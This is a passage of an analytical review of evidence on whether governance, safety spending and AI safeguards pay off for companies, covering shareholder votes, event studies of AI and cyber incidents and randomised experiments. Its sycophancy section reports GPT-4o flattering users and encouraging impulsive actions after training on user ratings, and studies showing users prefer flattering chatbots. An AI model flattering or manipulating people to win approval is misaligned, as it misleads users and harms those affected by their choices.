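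The results of the Airgas and Massachusetts studies, both of which Wang worked on, may be compatible. The average affected company in Massachusetts was smaller than almost 80% of the companies in the standard governance database, which covers the largest US firms. In that database, Daines and colleagues found that staggered boards were associated with a higher q at young companies that were hard to judge and a lower q at mature ones. This is only a correlation, so selection could explain it.

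The Massachusetts result also has weaknesses. About half of the affected companies were in information technology, which boomed in the 1990s. Daines and colleagues matched companies by industry and stopped in 1997 to avoid the peak of the boom. They also found no similar gain at 33 Massachusetts companies whose boards were already staggered and so were left unchanged by the law. But only about a quarter of those companies were in information technology, so this check could easily miss a boom specific to Massachusetts technology companies.

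An earlier study of the same law by Cremers, Litov and Sepe is harder to reconcile with their explanation. According to Daines and colleagues, it found a gain among Massachusetts companies in general but not among those whose boards the law had changed. If the law caused the gain, those companies should have shown it.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe also followed companies from 1978 to 2015 and found that value tended to rise after a company adopted a staggered board and fall after it removed one (*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Critics object that many companies that removed staggered boards in the 2000s were large firms whose q was already declining. In *Do Staggered Boards Matter for Firm Value?*, Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018) found generally insignificant effects between 1990 and 2013 and concluded that staggered boards help some firms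 and hurt others.

The results therefore differ partly because of statistical choices, such as how to treat a few extreme returns, and partly because the studies cover different companies. The studies also measure different things. A two-day price reaction reflects what investors expect, while a seven-year change in q includes the effects of whatever managers did with their extra protection.

### Why 50.1% is comparable to 49.9%

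Close shareholder votes provide natural experiments at many more companies. Companies where a proposal wins 80% of the vote probably differ in many ways from those where it wins 10%. But a single fund's vote may decide whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9%, so companies where it barely passes should be similar on average to those where it barely fails. Comparing these companies is a regression discontinuity design with a majority as the cutoff.

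Close votes also suit event studies because their results are a surprise. Investors can usually predict a landslide, but not whether a proposal will end up just above or just below 50%.

*The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) applied this method to 3,984 shareholder governance proposals at large US companies between 1997 and 2007. On the day of the vote, abnormal returns were 1.3 percentage points higher for proposals that narrowly passed than for those that narrowly failed. As one would expect, votes that passed or failed by large margins produced no significant reaction.

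Most of these votes were not binding, so a company could ignore the result. Companies adopted 31.1% of the proposals that passed and 3.2% of those that failed. If a vote has no other effects, then

gap in returns = (increase in the chance of adoption) × (value of adoption).

Cuñat and colleagues cite an estimate that passing raises a proposal's chance of adoption by 20.7 percentage points. Dividing the 1.3% price reaction by 0.207 would put the value of adoption at about 6.3%. They estimate a more cautious 2.8%, partly because they attribute a third of the price reaction to further proposals that a win makes more likely. That adjustment alone would lower the figure only to about 4.2%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of adoption.

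In the years after a narrow win, companies also made fewer acquisitions, invested less and had a higher q. The effect on return on equity was modest, according to Picker's (2011) summary of the research in *The Effect of Corporate Governance on Shareholder Value*.

Proposals to end staggered boards and poison pills produced much of the price effect. This supports Cohen and Wang's view for companies where about half of shareholders want such a change. Other proposals, such as those to make boards more independent, had a positive but weaker effect.

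### Managers can influence close votes

The method fails if companies can control which side of the cutoff they land on, and there is good evidence that some can. *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (Bach and Metzger, 2016) examined votes on governance proposals from 2003 to 2016. About 75% more proposals failed by up to one percentage point than passed by the same margin. If 110 proposals ended that close, for example, about 70 would have failed and 40 passed, whereas chance alone would produce about 55 of each. Managers would then have stopped about 15 of the 70 proposals that narrowly failed.

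Managers can influence close votes because they can usually see a running count before the meeting. If a proposal is about to pass, they can contact friendly shareholders who haven't voted yet, or exercise their own share options to get more votes.

This is a serious problem for the 1.3% estimate. Bach and Metzger found the imbalance on topics that managers typically oppose, including staggered boards and poison pills, and those topics also account for most of the price effect. They date the problem from 2003, and 57% of the proposals that Cuñat and colleagues studied went to a vote in that year or later. Investors could infer from a narrow defeat that managers are good at resisting shareholders, which would lower the share price and exaggerate the benefit of passing. The estimate could also understate the benefit if managers fight hardest against proposals that would do real damage.

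The published version of *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) concludes that researchers can't routinely use this method to find the effects of governance changes. A study limited to votes before 2003 would avoid most of the problem but would have fewer close votes.

### Votes on social responsibility

Social and environmental proposals are closer to AI safety, because many ask a company to spend money to benefit outsiders. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer 2013, a working paper later published in 2015) used the same method on 2,729 such proposals from 1997 to 2012. Those that narrowly passed produced an abnormal return 0.92 percentage points higher than those that narrowly failed. Given a 52% chance that a company would carry out a proposal, this implies that carrying one out raised shareholder value by about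 1.77%.

Flammer also found that sales and labour productivity grew faster after narrow wins, which suggests that customers and employees responded to the changes. The gains were larger at companies that had done little on social responsibility, so companies that already do a lot may gain less.

The main weakness is that few of the votes were close. About three-quarters of the proposals received less than 20% support, and only 61 came within five percentage points of a majority. If abnormal returns on the day of a meeting have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, comparing 30 narrow wins with 31 narrow defeats would give a margin of error of about one point either way, slightly more than the effect itself. Flammer gained precision by fitting curves to all 2,729 votes and measuring the jump between them at the cutoff. The results were similar with several kinds of curve, but they depend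 partly on proposals that fell far short of a majority.

The estimate also applies only to close votes. A proposal that half of shareholders support is probably more likely to be profitable than one that 90% reject, so Flammer's result doesn't show that social spending is generally profitable.

Some of the gain may also come at the expense of competitors. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2016), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that when a company narrowly passed such a proposal, its peers had lower abnormal returns than the peers of companies that narrowly rejected one. Peers of the companies that passed one also improved their social responsibility scores the following year. Investors may have expected these peers to lose customers or to pay for similar measures. In either case, one company's gain would overstate the gain to its industry, as in Tsoy's model of AI safety spending.

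### Support for AI proposals

Shareholders have voted on AI proposals at several large US companies since 2024, but the votes have rarely been close. The nearest to a majority appears to be a 2024 proposal at Netflix, which won 43.3% of the vote (Governance Intelligence, *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders*, 2024). It asked the company to publish a report on its use of AI, the board's role in overseeing it and any ethical guidelines it had adopted (PRI, *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC*).

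Support at the biggest technology companies has since fallen. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received an average of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks they are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. These are some of the results:

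| Company and year | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | Similar report | 37.5% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Assess the risks of using data improperly to develop AI | 12.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Assess the risks of using data improperly to develop AI | 10.2% |
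| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta understate support among ordinary shareholders, because the founders' special shares give them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If all shareholders voted and the founders opposed the proposals on data, only about 26% of the other votes at each company were in favour. The founders can also block any proposal they oppose, so these two companies are unlikely to provide useful close votes.

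There are too few close votes on AI proposals for this method to work. None of these proposals came within five percentage points of 50%. Only Netflix's came within ten, and it failed, so there is no narrow win to compare it with. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, a simple comparison would need about 75 narrow wins and 75 narrow defeats to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Flammer's. Even with enough close votes, a study of proposals like these would mainly measure the value of disclosure, because most of those in the table are requests for reports or assessments. It would show little about whether it pays to test a model for longer or delay its release.

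More close votes seem unlikely soon. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) reports that shareholders of Russell 3000 companies passed no social or environmental proposals in the first half of 2026. It cites estimates that shareholders submitted up to 40–50% fewer proposals of all kinds than in 2025. The US securities regulator had also largely stopped ruling on which proposals companies may leave off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none of them went to a vote.

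## Share-price losses after AI and cyber failures

Close votes on AI proposals are rare, but AI failures are common, and share prices can help measure their cost. The best-known case is from 2023, when a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language models, treats this as its most significant example of financial harm. A loss that large seems to imply that preventing AI failures is profitable.

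It doesn't follow without two more numbers. The yearly return on a preventive measure is

return = (fall in the chance of failure) × (loss per failure) − cost of the measure.

An event study estimates only the loss per failure. Suppose a failure would take 1%, or $100 million, off the value of a $10 billion company, and a testing programme costs $1.5 million a year. If the programme cuts the yearly chance of failure from 3% to 1%, it saves an average of $2 million a year, a net gain of $0.5 million. If it cuts the chance only to 2%, it saves $1 million, a net loss of $0.5 million. The loss per failure is the same in both cases, so the company can't judge whether the programme is worth buying without also estimating how much it reduces the chance of failure.

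The loss must also be one that the measure would have prevented. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that Alphabet's fall coincided with growing criticism of its technical readiness in AI. If investors sold because they thought Google was behind its rivals, checking the video more carefully might only have delayed the fall. Bard is also an extreme case. The same paper describes a Texas lawyer who had to pay $2,000 and a California law firm that had to pay $31,000 after filing documents with legal citations that AI had made up.

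### Event studies of AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that, on average, they reduced company value. The share prices of small companies fell more, as one would expect, since a $50 million cost is 5% of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.005% of a $1 trillion one. The losses were also larger in recent years.

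Song and colleagues found that accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. That would mean investors care most about whether the product works, which companies already have good reason to care about. But if the 120 failures were split evenly, there would be only 30 of each type. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the gap between any two types has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2 points, so parts of the ranking could easily be due to chance.

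Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported a far larger loss, with an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five US banks and financial firms. With so few firms, one collapse can produce an average like this. If four firms lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average loss would be 21%, although no firm lost close to that much. The 95% confidence interval would run from a 65% loss to a 23% gain. It would also be hard to tell whether the fifth firm collapsed because of AI or because of other news that week, such as an announcement of bad loans.

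Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. This could be reverse causation, because a struggling firm may spend less on testing its systems and so have more incidents.

Researchers now have much larger collections of AI incidents, but most of the incidents involve a few huge companies. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports, to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of those incidents.

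An event study has very little chance of detecting an ordinary loss at a company worth $3 trillion. General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million related to its self-driving unit, Cruise. A $500 million loss would be 0.017% of the larger company's value. If that company's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 63,000 such failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

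Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk behind it. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, in which case the share-price fall on the day of the incident understates what the failure cost. But company size could also explain the result. Allmendinger and colleagues found that eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% at 137 other companies. If the companies that disclose more are mostly very large, their shares would react less in percentage terms anyway.

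### What cyberattacks cost shareholders

Researchers have run event studies of cyberattacks since at least 2003, so this literature is more mature. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over the three days centred on the incident was −0.74%, close to the −0.77% that Kamiya and co-authors found in 2021.

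The new study differs in how it calculates the margin of error. Share prices fluctuate more than usual around a cyber incident, so a margin of error based on ordinary days is too narrow. Maréchal and colleagues corrected for this and for shares moving together, the problem that had undermined the evidence on Norway's quota. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and it usually has to be above about 2 or below about −2 for the estimate to be significant. The corrections moved it from −1.86 to −0.70, and none of the study's average losses remained significant.

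The correction for shares moving together may be too strict here, because these incidents were spread over a decade rather than concentrated in one week as in Norway. Without this part of the correction, the study's clearest estimate would be close to the usual 5% significance threshold. But the evidence was not especially strong even before correction. Maréchal and colleagues describe the uncorrected results as significant well below the 1% level, but their t-statistics correspond to levels between about 1% and 6%.

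The average loss could still be sizeable, because the corrected t-statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points. For a $10 billion company, the resulting range runs from a loss of about $280 million to a gain of about $130 million. Based on share prices alone, the company could justify anything from a large security budget to none.

Maréchal and colleagues still report an average loss of 1.3% for data breaches, in which someone gains access to confidential information. This estimate was significant only at the 10% level, or at the 5% level with a different estimation method. They tested 11 types of incident, so one such result could easily be due to chance. But the result is more credible because Campbell and co-authors found in 2003 that share prices fell significantly after breaches of confidential data but not after other security breaches.

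The evidence on health companies is much weaker. Maréchal and colleagues highlight an average loss of 5.2%, but it was not statistically significant in their main table and, judging by their dollar totals, is based on only about ten incidents. Their other estimation method gave a gain of 1.4% for the health sector, and showed a loss only for data breaches at health companies. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) reported the same losses for data breaches and health companies, but it is an earlier version of the same study, so it isn't separate evidence.

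Other researchers have found losses that last longer or affect more than the share price. Kamiya and co-authors found lower credit ratings or slower sales growth after cyberattacks. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that shares did 3.5% worse over the year after a data breach. Banks also lost deposits and other companies lost sales, which makes it more plausible that customers reacted to the breach. However, Ford (2023) found only weak evidence of an overall loss across 45 data breaches at listed companies in Europe.

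The largest recent figure comes from ISS's *Discerning Cyber Risk*, which covers companies in the Russell 3000 from 2022 to 2024. Those that reported significant cyber incidents underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average. *Cyber Incidents* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the gap "builds over time".

A gap that builds over months is harder to attribute to an incident than a three-day fall. Random movements in a share's price are about nine times as large over a year as over three days, and any error in the benchmark has longer to accumulate. In 2023 and 2024, a few giant technology companies produced much of the US market's rise. If ISS used a benchmark that weights companies by size, a typical company would probably have fallen behind it even without an incident.

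I expect the average loss to be real but small, probably less than 1% in the first few days, because studies using different data have repeatedly found losses of about that size.

Even then, the average cost of an incident can overstate what prevention is worth to a company. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about a typical company's yearly IT security budget. A measure that stops ordinary incidents but not the rare huge ones would save far less than the average suggests. Romanosky's figures also raise the possibility that companies spend modestly on security because doing so is most profitable.

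### Failures that never become public

All these studies miss failures that nobody reports. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 AI incidents from 2019 to 2026, all of which had attracted enough attention to enter the database. They dropped 398 because the records named no identifiable organisation, 400 because they could not confidently identify the company, and 243 because the company was private. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems on financial regulators' websites, none of which appeared in four prominent databases of AI incidents.

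If expensive failures are more likely to make the news, a study of publicised failures will overstate the average loss. Suppose a company has 100 failures. Ten make the news and cost $20 million each, and the other 90 cost $0.1 million each. The average cost is $2.1 million, but a researcher who counts only the failures in the news will estimate it at $20 million. A programme that prevents two randomly chosen failures would seem to save $40 million, when on average it saves about $4 million.

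Selection can also make losses look too small. For example, Maréchal and colleagues excluded companies worth less than $300 million, but small companies lost the most in the study by Song and colleagues. Selection could therefore bias estimates for a particular company in either direction, although I think overstating losses is the bigger danger when people argue from famous cases like Bard.

### When a failure moves rivals' shares

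Researchers often use the movements of an industry's shares to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the failure. This estimate is wrong if the failure also affects the rest of the industry. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020. Intel's shares fell sharply, while those of its competitor AMD rose. Good news for one company can also raise a competitor's shares. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose too.

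The table shows how this distorts the estimate for a failure that really lowers a company's share price by 5%. It assumes that the share normally moves one for one with its industry and that no other news comes out that day.

| Effect of the failure on rivals | Return predicted from the industry | Measured abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −5% |
| Rivals gain 1% as customers switch to them | +1% | −6% |
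| Rivals lose 2% as investors worry about the whole industry | −2% | −3% |

Johannesson and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, suggest leaving affected rivals out of the benchmark, using only the wider market as the benchmark, or looking at price movements within the day. AI makes it harder to know which companies to leave out. For example, when Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

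Spillovers also affect who benefits from prevention. If rivals gain from a company's failure, the industry as a whole loses less than the company does, as in Tsoy's model. If rivals lose, one company's safety spending protects them for free, so each company has too little reason to pay for it. Durongkadej and colleagues found that the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which would fit the case where rivals lose. But if the industry's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the average over five incidents would typically be off by about 0.45 points, more than three times the estimated loss.

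### Harm to people outside the company

Even with a perfect benchmark, a share-price loss would measure only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI was not in their sample because it is private, but it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

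They compared 1,901 of the remaining incidents with what the companies told investors before and after each incident. US rules require registered companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed no risk of this type in its annual reports before or after the changes.

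This is only indirect evidence about profit, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, and some companies may have lost money without disclosing it. But the gap also appeared within the same companies, so it is unlikely to reflect only differences in how openly companies report. A plausible explanation is that people can often sue a company that violates their privacy, whereas harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person a claim.

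A harm can be serious and still cost the company little. For example, when criminals use AI to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose their money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. Preventing the scams could therefore benefit society greatly while earning the company little.

Regulators can change this by fining companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI.

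This has a limit for catastrophes, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a failure caused $1 trillion of harm and the company responsible was worth $100 billion, other people would bear at least 90% of the harm even if a court held the company fully liable.

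## Randomised inspections, management advice and product tests

An experiment can estimate how much a safety measure reduces failures and how it affects the rest of the business, neither of which share prices show. If a researcher chooses at random which firms get the measure, strong and weak firms are equally likely to get it. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, which the margin of error takes into account.

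In testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) gave an example of how evaluations without random assignment can mislead. Members of a voluntary US workplace safety programme have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Injuries will still fall at some firms by luck, and only those firms can join, so all the members will seem to have improved. A certificate for responsible AI that firms could earn only after a year with few incidents would look effective for the same reason.

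Most randomised experiments are short, so they miss costs and benefits that take years to appear. If firms in the comparison group copy the measure, the gap between the groups shrinks even if the measure works. Results from small factories may also not hold at an AI company.

### Safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one and had a similar number of employees. All the firms had a single site and at least ten workers.

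The random choice matters because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

Levine and colleagues also counted workers' compensation claims instead of using firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In those logs, an inspection could seem to cause injuries that the firm would previously have failed to record. Studies of AI oversight could have the same problem if a new committee encourages staff to report more incidents.

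Compared with the other firms, inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. Converted from logarithms, the 95% confidence intervals run from a 2% to a 16% fall in injuries and from an 8% to a 40% fall in costs. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The effects on the firms' business were much smaller:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
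|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

None of these effects was statistically significant. Inspected firms were also no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference of about five firms. Credit ratings barely changed.

The study found that inspections made dangerous workplaces safer without detectable harm to the firms. It did not show that safety is profitable, because it did not measure profit and its tests could easily have missed a change in it. The average firm's compensation claims came to about $25,000 a year, so a 26% fall saves about $6,600. Levine's figures imply a yearly payroll of roughly $2.3 million. If new equipment and training cost a firm $10,000 a year, it would lose about $3,400 a year, counting only direct costs. That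 loss is about 0.15% of payroll, which is too small for any test of sales, jobs or survival to detect in a sample this size.

Levine estimates a larger saving of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years for employers and their insurers. This assumes, based on an insurer's survey of executives, that every dollar of claims comes with another $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production. It also leaves out what firms spent to comply. A separate estimate of about $230,000 counts workers' lost earnings, so it measures the value to society rather than the firm's return. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* nevertheless called inspections a "Bottom Line Booster" in its headline.

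The design is also slightly weaker than a true experiment. Levine and colleagues knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked at random but not the full list it had picked from, so they had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a selected firm, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". But the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, so a large bias seems unlikely.

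The result may also understate the effect of inspections, because uninspected firms may become safer if they fear a visit. But it may not apply well to AI, because workers' compensation makes employers or their insurers pay for injuries, whereas AI companies often pay nothing when their products harm strangers.

### Why firms leave profitable practices unused

An experiment in India provides some of the best evidence against the argument that firms choose their own governance well. If that argument were right, employers would prevent injuries without waiting for an inspector whenever doing so saved them money. People make the same argument about AI safety, saying that if it were profitable, firms would already be doing it.

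J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* summarises an experiment that Bloom and co-authors published in 2013. (J-PAL is a research network that promotes randomised trials.) The researchers randomly chose 11 of 17 textile firms near Mumbai to get extensive free consulting, and the other six served as a control group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at plants in both groups, then four more months at the first group's plants, helping managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as analysing quality defects every day and maintaining machines on a schedule.

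Defects fell by about half at these plants, output rose by 9.4%, and productivity rose by 16.6% within a year. The researchers estimated from the improvements in production, not from the firms' accounts, that yearly profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. An earlier draft, *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), put the gain at $230,000 and the commercial price of such consulting at about $250,000. On either estimate, the gain at one plant would cover that price in about a year.

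With only six firms in the comparison group, one firm's good or bad luck could change the result a lot. The researchers therefore used permutation tests, which recalculate the gap for other ways of splitting the firms. There are 12,376 ways to divide 17 firms into groups of 11 and six. If very few of them produce a gap as large as the real one, chance in the assignment is unlikely to explain it.

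The firms may still have been unusual, because only 17 of the 66 that the consultants approached agreed to take part. Those that refused the free help mainly said they didn't need it or that it would take too much of senior managers' time. On average, though, they had similar assets to the firms that accepted and were about as well managed.

Firms seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. They often hadn't heard of the less common ones. They knew about others, such as measuring defects, but didn't believe these would raise profits. Many thought their quality was fine because it matched that of other local firms. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that later got the full consulting recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily and none had a standard system for acting on them. Competition didn't quickly remove badly managed firms,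 because it was hard for new firms to enter the market and for better-managed ones to grow.

This is good evidence that a practice can be profitable even though most firms don't use it. The textile firms could see stained cloth and broken machines every day and still missed an opportunity that the researchers later described as doubling profits on average. An AI company would find it much harder to notice the benefit of preventing an accident that happens once in 20 years.

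But this doesn't mean an unused safety measure is likely to be profitable. The consultants chose practices that were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories, and few AI safety measures have a comparable record. Firms that misjudge which practices are profitable can also keep oversight that costs more than it is worth.

### What remained after eight years

In 2017 the researchers went back to all 17 firms, and they report the results in Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), *Do Management Interventions Last?*. Both groups had dropped some of the practices:

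| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before | End of the first study | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with full consulting | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The gap between the groups, adjusted for where each plant started, was about 20 percentage points in 2017, almost the same as in 2011. Output per worker was 35% higher at the firms that had received full consulting, although the researchers had to infer this from basic data and did not measure profit again. These firms also went on to buy more consulting themselves, which suggests they found it useful.

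Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager had changed or the directors were busier. A company that sets up an AI review process might also lose it when the person who runs it leaves.

The practices spread widely within firms but very little between them. In the first two years, executives copied many of the practices to plants where the consultants had never worked. If the researchers had compared plants within the same firm, this copying would have hidden part of the benefit. The lack of copying between firms made the comparison between firms more reliable and also helps explain how such large differences in management could last.

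### When users prefer a flattering model

AI companies routinely run randomised experiments such as A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. These tests are cheap and fairly good at showing what users like, but users may prefer a less safe product.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this happened. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

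Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user results and began to withdraw it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

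The A/B test may have measured users' reactions correctly but still have been a poor guide to whether to launch. A small test can easily miss rare harm. Suppose a new model seriously harms one user in 50,000. In a test on 10,000 users, there is an 82% chance that it harms nobody, but among 100 million users it would harm about 2,000. A small test also can't measure the effect of public criticism, which usually begins only when many people have the product.

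The episode is weaker evidence about profit. OpenAI's account has no figures for subscriptions or returning users, so it is unclear whether keeping the flattering model would have made or lost money. The company may have withdrawn it to protect its reputation, its users, or both.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested people's preference for flattery in three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of what they had done. People with the approving chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

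This is a stated intention, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back. The comparison was also extreme. The instructions told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed flattery. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. A company choosing between a flattering model and a balanced one might therefore see a smaller difference in demand.

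Even so, the result suggests that customers won't always reward the safer product. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic seems to reduce demand for it only a little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw such a warning. It lowered how likely they said they were to return to the chatbot by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. If people behaved as they said they would, a less flattering competitor would gain few customers from the warning.

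### What buyers say and what they pay

Consumers might still pay for safety when it protects them directly. Survey answers are weak evidence of this, because people can say they value something without giving up anything for it. Privacy research has often found a gap between the concern people express and what they do.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, avoided this problem by using real money. In their online experiment, 610 people could let an AI system personalise a shopping task. Personalisation earned them more, but for most it also risked leaking their data to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. They later bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round.

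The bidding rule gave people a reason to bid what the label was worth to them. Each person names the most they would pay, and the rule sets a price that doesn't depend on the bid. Anyone who bid at least that much buys at that price. Someone who values the label at $2 would miss a good deal by bidding $1 if the price were $1.50, and would overpay by bidding $3 if the price were $2.50. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar rule for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, so the method also works for whole products.

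On average, people bid more than the theoretical optimum for the privacy label. Some may have disliked the risk or the loss of privacy itself, and others may have misjudged the label's value. When people knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same as when they faced an equally costly random surcharge instead. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak made them less likely to use it. A company that can credibly state a risk might therefore win customers from one that is vague about it.

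This is fairly good evidence that some people will pay for assurance about AI, but the stakes were small and the label worked perfectly. Erlei and colleagues note that real privacy labels often don't match companies' practices. They also cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for more privacy. Since the label protected the buyer, we can infer little from the result about whether people would pay to protect strangers.

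*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to an AI audit. In it, 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. The adviser had either no quality assurance, a certificate from a reliable agency, or a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account. Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on how far people trusted the adviser or how much money they gave it. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected their trust far more. The money was imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own savings. But if customers judge an AI system mainly by its results, an audit will earn its developer little until something goes wrong.

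Surveys add a little to this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for AI services, but trust was not significantly linked to how much they would pay. This correlation doesn't show that trust makes people willing to pay, since people who find AI useful may both trust it and want to buy it. Stated amounts are also hard to interpret. *LifeVal* (2026) ranked tasks by how much people said they would pay for AI help, and the ranking only moderately matched outside measures such as household spending and the wages of people who do similar work.

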